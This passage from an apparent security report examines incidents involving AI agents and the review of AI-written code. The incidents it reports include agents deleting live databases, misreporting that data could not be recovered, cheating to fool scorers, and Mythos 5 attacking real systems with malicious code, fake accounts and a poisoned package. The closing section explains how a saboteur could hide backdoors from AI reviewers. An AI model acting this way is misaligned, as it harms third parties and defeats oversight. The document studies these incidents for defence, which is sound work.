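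### Deletions without an attacker

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes, as Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*. The software investor Jason Lemkin had spent nine days using the agent to build an app around a database of business contacts and had told it to freeze the code. But the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still change the live database.

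A second failure followed when Lemkin asked about recovering the data. The Stack, a technology news site, notes that the model said the deletion was irreversible and Lemkin seemed to believe it, although Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered databases. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit did recover the data. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reports that the company then introduced separate databases and safer rollback. If an agent works on a development database separate from the live one, the same mistake destroys only test data.

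A similar deletion in 2026 took nine seconds. PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to the hosting company, Railway. Nobody had to confirm the deletion. The agent had been doing routine work in a test environment when its login details didn't match. Instead of asking for help, it looked for a workaround and found an access token in an unrelated file, according to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*. PocketOS had created the token for routine work and didn't know that it also gave access to the live system.

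Both headlines about PocketOS draw on the agent's own explanation that it had guessed instead of verifying. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model's explanation of an earlier action is also generated text and can be wrong. Replit's agent had already given false information about a rollback feature, which could easily be checked. The token's permissions and the lack of a confirmation step are better established, and they would have been dangerous whatever led the agent to use the token.

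Anthropic disclosed a deletion of its own in its August 2026 risk report. According to rud.is' commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs that other people and programs had scheduled there. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because automated monitoring didn't cover these agents. Mowshowitz points out that the accident led staff to discover the agents and shut them down. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks.

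These cases don't show how often agents delete things by mistake, because successful tasks don't make the news. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* doesn't give a rate either, because it is a collection of known examples. It lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved some deception as well as overreach. An agent that meant to delete only its own jobs but also deleted others wouldn't belong on that list, although the loss would be the same.

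### How often agents cheat

Agents can also cause harm by taking a forbidden shortcut to finish a task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers.

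*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains the design of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched in December 2026 and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and each agent attempts every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

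The differences between the 20 models are very large:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A company can therefore greatly reduce its runtime risk by choosing a different model. But even the best score isn't negligible for an agent that works all day. If every run carried an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs would be about 55%. The real figure could be lower if everyday work gives models fewer reasons to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios do. However, real tasks can be impossible or badly specified in ways no tester has thought of, and many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had been stuck on tasks they couldn't complete honestly.

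### Defences and what they leave out

Better models and training make harmful outputs rarer, while other defences limit the damage those outputs can do. Anthropic argues that limiting the damage matters more as agents gain access. A year earlier, it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Such access is now routine because it makes developers more productive, so a single failure could do more damage, even though failures have become less likely.

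**Least privilege** means giving a program only the permissions it needs, such as a restricted database account for version B. Such an account can't protect the records the employee is allowed to see, which for a finance director may be all of them. Least privilege also requires the company to know what each credential can do, which PocketOS didn't.

**Restricted outputs** limit what the model can ask for. Auth0's *Trusting AI Output?* discusses a sales tool much like version B and recommends that the program write the query while the model supplies only values. For the May question, the model might return this:

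```
{"report": "team_total", "month": "2026-05"}
```

The program would check that the month is valid, take the employee's team from the login and run a stored query. Even a model under an attacker's control could then only request an approved report. But the employee could no longer ask which team's taxi bills had risen fastest, unless a developer had already written that report. As a compromise, the model could choose from approved columns, filters and groupings, and the program would build the query from them. These formats don't let the program check whether the model picked the right month. If a value is free text, such as the reason for a refund, it can still carry an injected instruction to the next model that reads it.

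**Sandboxes** contain generated code, but they can't protect what people put inside them or prevent misuse of connections left open. They can also make an agent harder to watch. Anthropic found that the virtual machine around Claude Cowork kept out the security software that many companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators can retrieve the agent's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Its experience also suggests that reviewers should concentrate on the parts a company builds itself, because the widely used isolation software in Anthropic's products held up, while the connection filter that failed in the Cowork case was Anthropic's own.

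**Human approval** can stop a harmful action before it happens if the person reads and understands the request. Claude Code originally required approval for every command, file change and network connection, and users approved about 93% of the requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew. A sandbox that let the agent work freely within limits cut the number of requests by 84%.

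Approval works best when a program asks for it rarely, before irreversible actions. A confirmation step might have saved PocketOS's database, since a request to delete a live system would have looked out of place during routine work in a test environment. Approval is less useful when the danger is hard to see. An office worker may not be able to judge a technical command, and even an expert could approve version B's May query without noticing that it lacks the condition on who may see the total. Automatic approval also has gaps, and Anthropic's version lets through about 17% of the actions in which an agent goes further than the user wanted.

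**Logs** let a company find out what happened and look for similar cases. The Isle of Man's guidance recommends recording prompts, outputs, uses of tools and administrative changes. With such a record, Anthropic might have been able to say whether its agent had really meant to delete only its own jobs. But even a complete log can fail to reveal an attack. If an injected instruction makes an agent send a file through an approved service, the log shows a successful, authorised request. Logs can also spread an attack, because agents read them too. When staff at Anthropic shared the prompt from the February exercise in an internal chat, a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read it. They added a marker to the conversation to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

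**Rollback** restores an earlier state, so if version B deletes last month's expenses, the company can recover them. It works only if the backup survives and somebody knows how to use it. PocketOS's agent deleted the backups along with the database, so credentials that can delete the original should not give access to the backup. Anything people added after the last backup is still lost. Rollback also can't undo effects outside the system. If version B shows an employee everyone else's expenses, the employee will still have seen them after the rollback.

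## What happens when one agent both writes code and acts?

A coding agent writes some text that a company will keep and some that takes effect within seconds. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a monthly report on taxi spending to the expense tool. The agent edits two source files, which will go into a pull request. It runs commands to search the project, install a package and start the tests. It also writes a short script to fill a test database with invented taxi receipts, runs the script once and then deletes the script.

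When one agent both writes code and acts, the same model produces all of the text in one session. It is therefore more useful to classify each piece of text by whether it takes effect before anyone reads it and whether it persists (stays in use after the session) than by whether the agent is "writing code" or "acting".

| What the agent produces | Does it take effect before anyone reads it? | Does it persist? |
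|---|---|---|
| Edits to source files | No, if someone reviews them before they run | Yes |
| Commands | Yes, unless the user approves each one | No |
| Throwaway scripts | Yes, unless the user opens and reads them first | No |

Text an agent writes carries runtime risk if it takes effect without anyone reading it, and development-time risk if it persists in a codebase. The table in this report classifies the text rather than its effects, which can last much longer than the text is in use. For example, the deletion of a database table remains after the command that caused it has finished running, which may take only a second.

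The same answers apply to commands and throwaway scripts, but a script is harder to supervise. A user who approves a command such as `python fill_test_data.py` sees the script's name but not its code. If the agent later deletes the script, an investigator may have only the session log to work from.

The answers can also change during a session. An agent usually tests the source files it has just edited, so it runs them before anyone else has read them. If the test connects to the live database by mistake, a faulty edit can destroy records before there is a pull request to review. Conversely, a throwaway script can become part of the codebase if a developer finds it useful and adds it, perhaps with little review because it already seems to work.

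Some of what an agent writes takes effect before anyone reads it and then persists, such as code changes it is allowed to merge without review, packages it publishes, and notes it saves for its next session. These can do harm repeatedly before anyone looks at them.

### How each risk can cause the other

Text that an agent reads while working can lead it to write a security flaw. Suppose someone files a bug report saying that the expense tool's summary page crashes because of the check that controls who may see each total. The agent accepts the explanation and removes the check. This was prompt injection if the person intended it, but the code is just as insecure if they were mistaken. The reviewer sees a small change that stops a crash, and may never see the report that led to it. Once merged, the flaw is an ordinary vulnerability that would remain even if the company stopped using AI.

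Merged code can also give a later agent too much power. In the earlier example, a model connected the expense tool to its database through an administrator's account. PocketOS's access token and the outdated instructions behind Anthropic's deleted computing jobs had a similar effect, regardless of who created them.

Many projects keep instruction files for coding agents, and a problem can pass from an agent into these files and from the files to later agents. An agent can edit such a file like any other, and a reviewer may skim the change as documentation. After the merge, every later agent reads it as an instruction. Static analysis is of little use because the file is mostly ordinary English.

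### AISI's incident of July 2026

In July 2026, an agent that AISI was testing tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents were supposed to break into simulated networks and find a protected piece of data. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

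AISI counted 19 such actions, though it says they belonged to a few connected lines of behaviour and were not separate incidents. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

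In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted a pull request containing malicious code and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, describes an illustration from AISI's technical report in which the agent briefly had access to that environment. So even code that nobody merges can take effect if someone runs it to see what it does.

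The agent also left instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read and follow them. If one of those tools had followed them, one organisation's runtime failure could have become a flaw in another's codebase. AISI says the most serious attempts failed, and it has found no resulting real-world harm. But one agent left public messages explaining how other agents working on the same challenge could reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

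The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself, but on 28 July its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour, staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

The test conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, partly to let them download tools, so they did not break out of their sandbox when they went online. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and had not told the agents to avoid real systems or people. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in this position attacked real targets.

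Mistakes in the set-up made the task harder in some runs. The prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. This doesn't fully explain the behavior, since an agent sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

AISI saw only a few events, under very specific conditions, and can't say how likely they would be elsewhere. It has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. In August, it was unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

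### Did the model know that the maintainer was real?

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated that question for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary so that it can keep working. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before it submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools so that it couldn't harm anyone.

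After about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even after 16 additions, it went ahead in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Five of the six other models also often went ahead in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. A company therefore can't reliably predict what an agent will do by asking it whether an action is acceptable.

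The researchers then built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see how widespread the behaviour was. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
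| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Some of the low scores are more reassuring than others. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so it might attack more often where an attack was easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results from its tools were fabricated.

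### The malicious package

In an earlier test, code that Mythos 5 wrote did reach other people's computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a similar exercise built by Irregular, an outside company. The prompt said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the agent could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had given the model access on purpose.

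Mythos 5 found instructions among the exercise's invented documents for a fictional company's new developers to install a certain package from PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. No package of that name existed. The model reasoned that the company's systems would install whatever appeared under the name, so it wrote a malicious package and published it.

Package names invented by models create the same opening, but here the name came from a document and the model supplied the malicious code. This was not prompt injection, because the document didn't tell the model to attack anything. A filter that looked for hidden instructions would therefore have found none.

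The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 obtained credentials from that scanner and used them to get into more of the company's infrastructure. Mythos 5 had no information about the company when it published the package. PyPI's security systems then removed the package automatically.

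Anthropic found this incident and two others in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. At the time, it judged them to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software around the model.) On this view, the model attacked real systems because it treated the statements in its prompt as true.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind, and it attributed the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and partly to recklessness in pursuit of a task. When its researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 single results from the incident, without the preceding history, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged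 possible harm more often but acted much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements.

The revised account still includes the operational failure, since Anthropic still thinks none of these incidents would have happened in properly isolated environments. Anthropic also found no sign that the model had any goal beyond the exercise. But if a company fixed only the network connection, its model might still do the same thing the next time it found a way out.

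Anthropic then tested newer models in a simulated exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. In AISI's scenarios, the same two newer models tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1% of runs. The studies counted different actions, and a model may also be more likely to take a forbidden action when no permitted one would solve the exercise. In Anthropic's tests, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might do so less often in a real one.

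A wider search found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, from January 2026, about three months before the apparent first case. A scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four independently, and AISI is sharing the transcripts of its own incident with METR for another review.

### What each side could have stopped

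For AISI, the malicious pull request was a failure of runtime containment. An agent wrote the code during a test, and AISI did not intend to keep it. The code mattered because the agent could send it to a public website. A review of the evaluation's own source code would have found the open internet connection, but AISI already knew about it and had accepted the risk.

For the open-source project, the same text was a proposed change to its codebase and therefore a development-time risk. The maintainer could not control AISI's network or see the agent's instructions or logs, but could protect the project by reviewing the change and rejecting it.

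AISI could have stopped the attack before it reached anyone else. The agents needed to download tools, but they didn't need to create accounts, contact strangers or submit code. As with Claude Cowork, a list of approved addresses would not have been enough, because GitHub both supplies tools and accepts pull requests. AISI says it will add finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task has a solution within its scope. With live monitoring, staff might have stepped in on 25 July instead of 28 July.

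Clearer instructions would probably have helped too. Anthropic thinks its models would likely have stayed off the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. In AISI's replay, an explicit prohibition stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 runs, while 16 pieces of evidence had never stopped it. The researchers put the prohibition in the summary of earlier work, and it might have worked better in the main instructions. But even one failure in 25 would be too many for a safeguard against attacks on strangers. AISI (2026) concluded in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

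The maintainer stopped the merge, and the person who tried the code limited the damage by isolating it. AISI still describes the margin in several cases as narrow, because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. A maintainer who lets a coding assistant act on public comments also faces a runtime risk. Careful review of pull requests won't remove it, since the assistant may run a command before there is any code to review. The project can reduce the risk by limiting what the assistant is allowed to do when it handles text from strangers.

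In the package case, Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began and watched the logs during them. PyPI could only react once the package was public. Its automatic removal was quick, but 15 systems had already run the code.

Unlike the maintainer, the owners of those systems had no step at which they could refuse the code. A pull request can't change a project until someone accepts it, but anyone can publish a new package, and a computer set to install packages automatically will run it without anyone's approval. The security company could still have limited the damage by keeping useful credentials off its scanner. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install, which would defeat much of the purpose of scanning them.

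## How well does review catch flaws in AI-written code?

In a 2026 test on 265 real code changes, the best AI reviewers found about three-quarters of the security flaws, but AI reviewers generally did worse on logic errors. Researchers have measured human reviewers less thoroughly, though several studies found that people often overlook security unless asked to check it. A company whose models write most of its code can also produce more than its staff have time to read.

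### What each check can find

A team can check a proposed change in four ways:

| Check | How it works | Tends to find | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | A tool compares the source code with patterns of known flaws | SQL injection, passwords written into the code | Missing access checks, errors of logic |
| Tests | A program runs the code and compares the results with expected ones | Features that don't work | Anything nobody thought to test |
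| AI reviewer | A model reads the change, and often the rest of the project, and comments on problems | Many known kinds of flaw, including some that static analysis can't detect | Errors of logic, flaws that involve many files |
| Human reader | A colleague reads the change, knowing what the software is for | Code that does the wrong thing or is hard to follow | Security flaws, if the reader isn't looking for them |

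Version A of the expense tool could pass all four checks. Its query is parameterised and its totals are right, so static analysis and ordinary tests wouldn't flag it. An AI reviewer or a colleague could catch the flaw only by applying the rule that employees shouldn't see other teams' figures, and the codebase may not record that rule.

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) points out that static analysis finds only what somebody has programmed it to find. It therefore misses flaws that depend on who is allowed to do what, or on how several services work together. A missing access check is especially hard to detect because no single line looks wrong. Developers could program their tool to flag any query on the expenses table that doesn't limit results to the user's team, but somebody has to think of that rule first.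 Tests have the same limit, because somebody has to think of testing whether a user can get another team's total.

Static analysis can also miss the kinds of flaw it is meant to find. In *SecDrift* (2026), two static analysis tools flagged nothing in six categories of AI-written programs. Two researchers then read 90 of the programs, 15 from each category. Some came from tasks that could not have produced the flaw in question, but others were vulnerable, most often because of cross-site scripting or weak cryptography.

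### How many security flaws do AI reviewers find?

Early AI reviewers did badly. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) found that GitHub's tool often missed SQL injection and cross-site scripting, and commented mostly on style and typos.

Newer models do much better. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into nine widely used projects, including the Firefox browser. Each model received the change, its commit message and the project's source code, but no hint about the flaw. A model got credit only if another model judged that it had explained the actual cause of the vulnerability.

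| AI reviewer | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% |

The differences among the top four are not statistically significant. On average, the models found nearly three-quarters of the memory errors, such as using memory after the program has released it, but only about half of the logic errors. They found about 70% of flaws caused by code in a single file and less than 40% of those that involved five or more files. In 68% of the misses, the model commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. Such a comment could still lead a developer to the right file, but a developer who trusted it might fix the wrong thing.

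These projects are systems software, written in C, C++ and Rust, and business software tends to have other problems. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri tested AI reviewers on past vulnerabilities at Airbnb, where they work. Many of these were gaps in authorisation, like the one in version A. GPT-5.5 did best at reviewing the pull requests that had introduced the flaws, finding 57% of 40. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 72%. They had also improved the reviewer's instructions by studying its failures, which they acknowledge can fit the instructions too closely to the test cases. When the models searched a whole repository instead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, finding 69% of 49 flaws.

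The flaws in these two tests had all got past whatever review the teams used, so they may be harder to spot than most. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) has the opposite bias, because it consists of issues that human reviewers had raised. AI tools found only about 40% of these issues, but the benchmark gave them no credit for finding problems that the reviewers had missed. Neither kind of test can show whether people or models are better reviewers overall.

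### False alarms and faulty repairs

An AI reviewer's detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate, the share of sound changes it objects to, because a reviewer could catch every flaw by objecting to every change. Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test that did, in which twelve current models reviewed pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs written as code. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that models often judged correct code faulty.

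Developers who receive too many false alarms may stop using the reviewer. OpenAI therefore accepted that its own reviewer would find somewhat fewer flaws in exchange for fewer false alarms, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They want comments that maximise this value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

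By this formula, even a correct comment can have a negative value, for example if it points out a typing error in somebody's private notebook.

Yang and colleagues found that the software around a model can raise or lower the share of flaws it detects. GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate was 8.3 percentage points lower with OpenAI's security plugin than with OpenAI's general coding tool, mostly because the model more often reported nothing. Anthropic's security software raised Claude Opus 5.5's detection rate by 7.7 percentage points, but it cost about ten times as much and produced more comments for people to read.

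A team can also send an AI reviewer's findings directly back to the model that wrote the code. Surikov tested this with four Claude models on 26 Python tasks in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026). After the repairs, static analysis found 42% fewer problems on average, or 57% fewer when the model had also received the first static analysis results. The 57% figure may overstate the benefit, because the model had seen the kinds of problems the final scan would detect. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced a new kind of problem, so repaired code needs another check.

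### What human reviewers notice

Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability in an online experiment reported in *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022). Most of the 150 participants had at least three years of professional experience. A security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers had tailored it to the change.

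Unless they are asked to look for security problems, many people check only whether the code works. In the 14 coding sessions in *From Preventive to Reactive*, only two participants caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed a missing access check that would have let any user change another person's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there were other security concerns. The remaining 12 either didn't review for security or were satisfied with code that still contained vulnerabilities, which fits the overconfidence that earlier user studies found.

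Labelling code as AI-written may not help reviewers much. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. Some parts were labelled as AI-generated, although people had written all of the code. Participants spent longer looking at labelled code, up to 60% longer when it was complex, but their eye movements didn't suggest that they inspected it more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

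Beliefs about who wrote the code can also distract reviewers from its merits. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two AI-written repairs for each of four real vulnerabilities. The researchers then falsely told participants that a human had written one of the repairs and let them choose again. Most ignored this information, but there were signs of a bias toward switching to the supposedly human repair, and some participants admitted to it.

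*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises research showing that many AI-written pull requests get no review at all. When people do review AI-written code, they seem to need more time. An analysis of 278,790 review conversations found that reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. That could mean reviewers found more problems, or that AI agents were worse at responding to their comments.

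### Do models overlook their own mistakes?

AI tools now often review pull requests that other AI tools wrote. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) calls this "closed-loop AI review", though people may also have reviewed the same changes. If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may miss the same flaws both times. The evidence for this is mixed, partly because most experiments can't separate the effect of a reviewer's relationship to the writer from the effect of its skill.

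OpenAI's coding agent and code reviewer use the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer consistently found a larger share of known issues in human-written code than in the agent's code. In everyday use, 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by the agent led to a change, compared with 53% on human-written ones. Shared blind spots could explain both results, but the agent's code may also have been harder to check. OpenAI didn't give the same code to an unrelated reviewer, which could have helped distinguish between these explanations.

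Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, did compare two reviewers on the same code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each solved 116 programming problems, and each then reviewed both sets of answers and could rewrite them. The table gives the share of answers that worked:

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed | GPT-5.5 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
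| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own answers considerably, so it could catch some of its own mistakes. But it made Claude's answers worse by replacing some correct ones with wrong ones. Claude was the better reviewer of both sets, which suggests that the reviewer's skill mattered more than whether it had written the code. The reviewers couldn't run the code, and the experiment tested whether programs worked, not whether they were secure.

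A second review by a different model may help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude, a third of them code, that contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

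*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated the same code as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own earlier output in a conversation. Simply telling a model that it had written the code did not have this effect. A team can therefore avoid much of the bias by starting the review in a new session.

Some of the favouritism that models appear to show towards their own code is a preference for its style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku preferred its own solutions to DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time. Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's about 64% of the time. Much of the difference came from Claude's preference for code with written explanations. When the researchers standardised the style, no significant self-preference remained.

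### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, shows how quickly the amount of code to review can grow. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. But the number of lines still matters for review. The 80% figure is more likely to be too low, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code, and people didn't write all of the rest by hand.

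An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes at Anthropic before they can be merged. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. Those bugs had escaped the company's existing checks, so the reviewer might catch a larger share of ordinary bugs. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate and doesn't say how many of the bugs were security flaws.

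Anthropic also thinks Claude's code is now about as good as its engineers' code, after being somewhat worse in late 2025, and expects it to be better within a year. This view is based on the opinions of staff, who don't all agree, and is mainly about how easily another engineer can understand the code and build on it. Code that is easy to understand can still lack an access check. Anthropic also reports that the growing volume of Claude's code has made human review a bottleneck.

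### When people can't read everything

A simple example shows the effect this bottleneck can have. Its rates are all invented, although the AI reviewer's rate matches Anthropic's figure of one-third.

Suppose 5% of a company's code changes contain a flaw. An AI reviewer reads every change and catches a third of the flaws. Human reviewers have time to read only 1,000 changes, chosen at random, and they catch half of the flaws the AI missed in those changes.

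| | 1,000 changes | 8,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes | 50 | 400 |
| The AI reviewer catches | about 17 | about 133 |
| People catch | about 17 | about 17 |
| Flaws left | about 17 | 250 |

The number of changes has risen eightfold, but the number of flaws left has risen fifteenfold, because people now read only one change in eight. In general:

flaws left = N × f × (1 − a) × (1 − s × h)

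Here N is the number of changes, f the share with a flaw, a the AI reviewer's detection rate, s the share of changes that people read, and h the human detection rate.

The AI reviewer would have to catch about 96% of the flaws to bring the total back to 17 without people spending more time on review. At 78.1%, the best rate in Yang's test, about 82 would remain. Choosing more carefully which changes people read would not be enough on its own. Even if every flaw that the AI reviewer missed were in the 1,000 changes people read, they would still miss half of them, leaving 133.

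False alarms make the shortage worse. If the AI reviewer objected to 10% of the 7,600 sound changes, it would raise 760 false alarms alongside the 133 correct alarms. Sorting through them would take most of the time people have. At the lowest and highest false-alarm rates in the hardware test, 2% and 59%, it would raise 152 and 4,484 false alarms, respectively.

The example may also overstate how many flaws the human reviewers catch. If they tend to overlook the same flaws as the AI reviewer, such as missing access checks, they would catch fewer than half of the flaws it missed.

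### Why backdoors are harder to catch than accidents

Accidental flaws tend to follow patterns. A model that mishandles log entries in one file will probably do so in others, so once a team finds the first case, it can search for the rest. Because nobody chose these flaws for being hard to spot, a reviewer's average detection rate is a reasonable guide to how many the reviewer will catch.

An adversary can choose flaws that reviewers tend to overlook, so the average detection rate is much less useful in that case. All eight models in Yang's test missed the same 23 flaws, most of them logic errors. If their misses had been independent and every flaw equally hard to find, the expected number of flaws missed by all eight would have been about 0.05, so the models evidently share some weaknesses. The flaws in that test were accidental, but a saboteur that could recognise such cases in advance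 would face a detection rate close to zero, not 78%.

An AI that writes a code change can also influence how reviewers see it, because the AI usually writes the description too. Yang and colleagues cite research in which the framing of a change biased AI reviewers.

A saboteur might know the reviewer's weaknesses especially well if both were the same model. OpenAI watches for signs that its model is learning to avoid its own checks, but Trębacz and colleagues say they have no clean way to measure this directly. Instead, they compare how often the reviewer finds real problems in AI-written and human-written code, and they have seen no meaningful decline. This comparison could show that the reviewer is becoming less effective in general, but it would be unlikely to reveal a few well-hidden backdoors, because flaws the reviewer misses aren't counted.

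Livshits argues that an AI checker's failure to find a vulnerability is weak evidence that none exists, because the checker has a limited budget while an attacker can concentrate on one target and keep trying.

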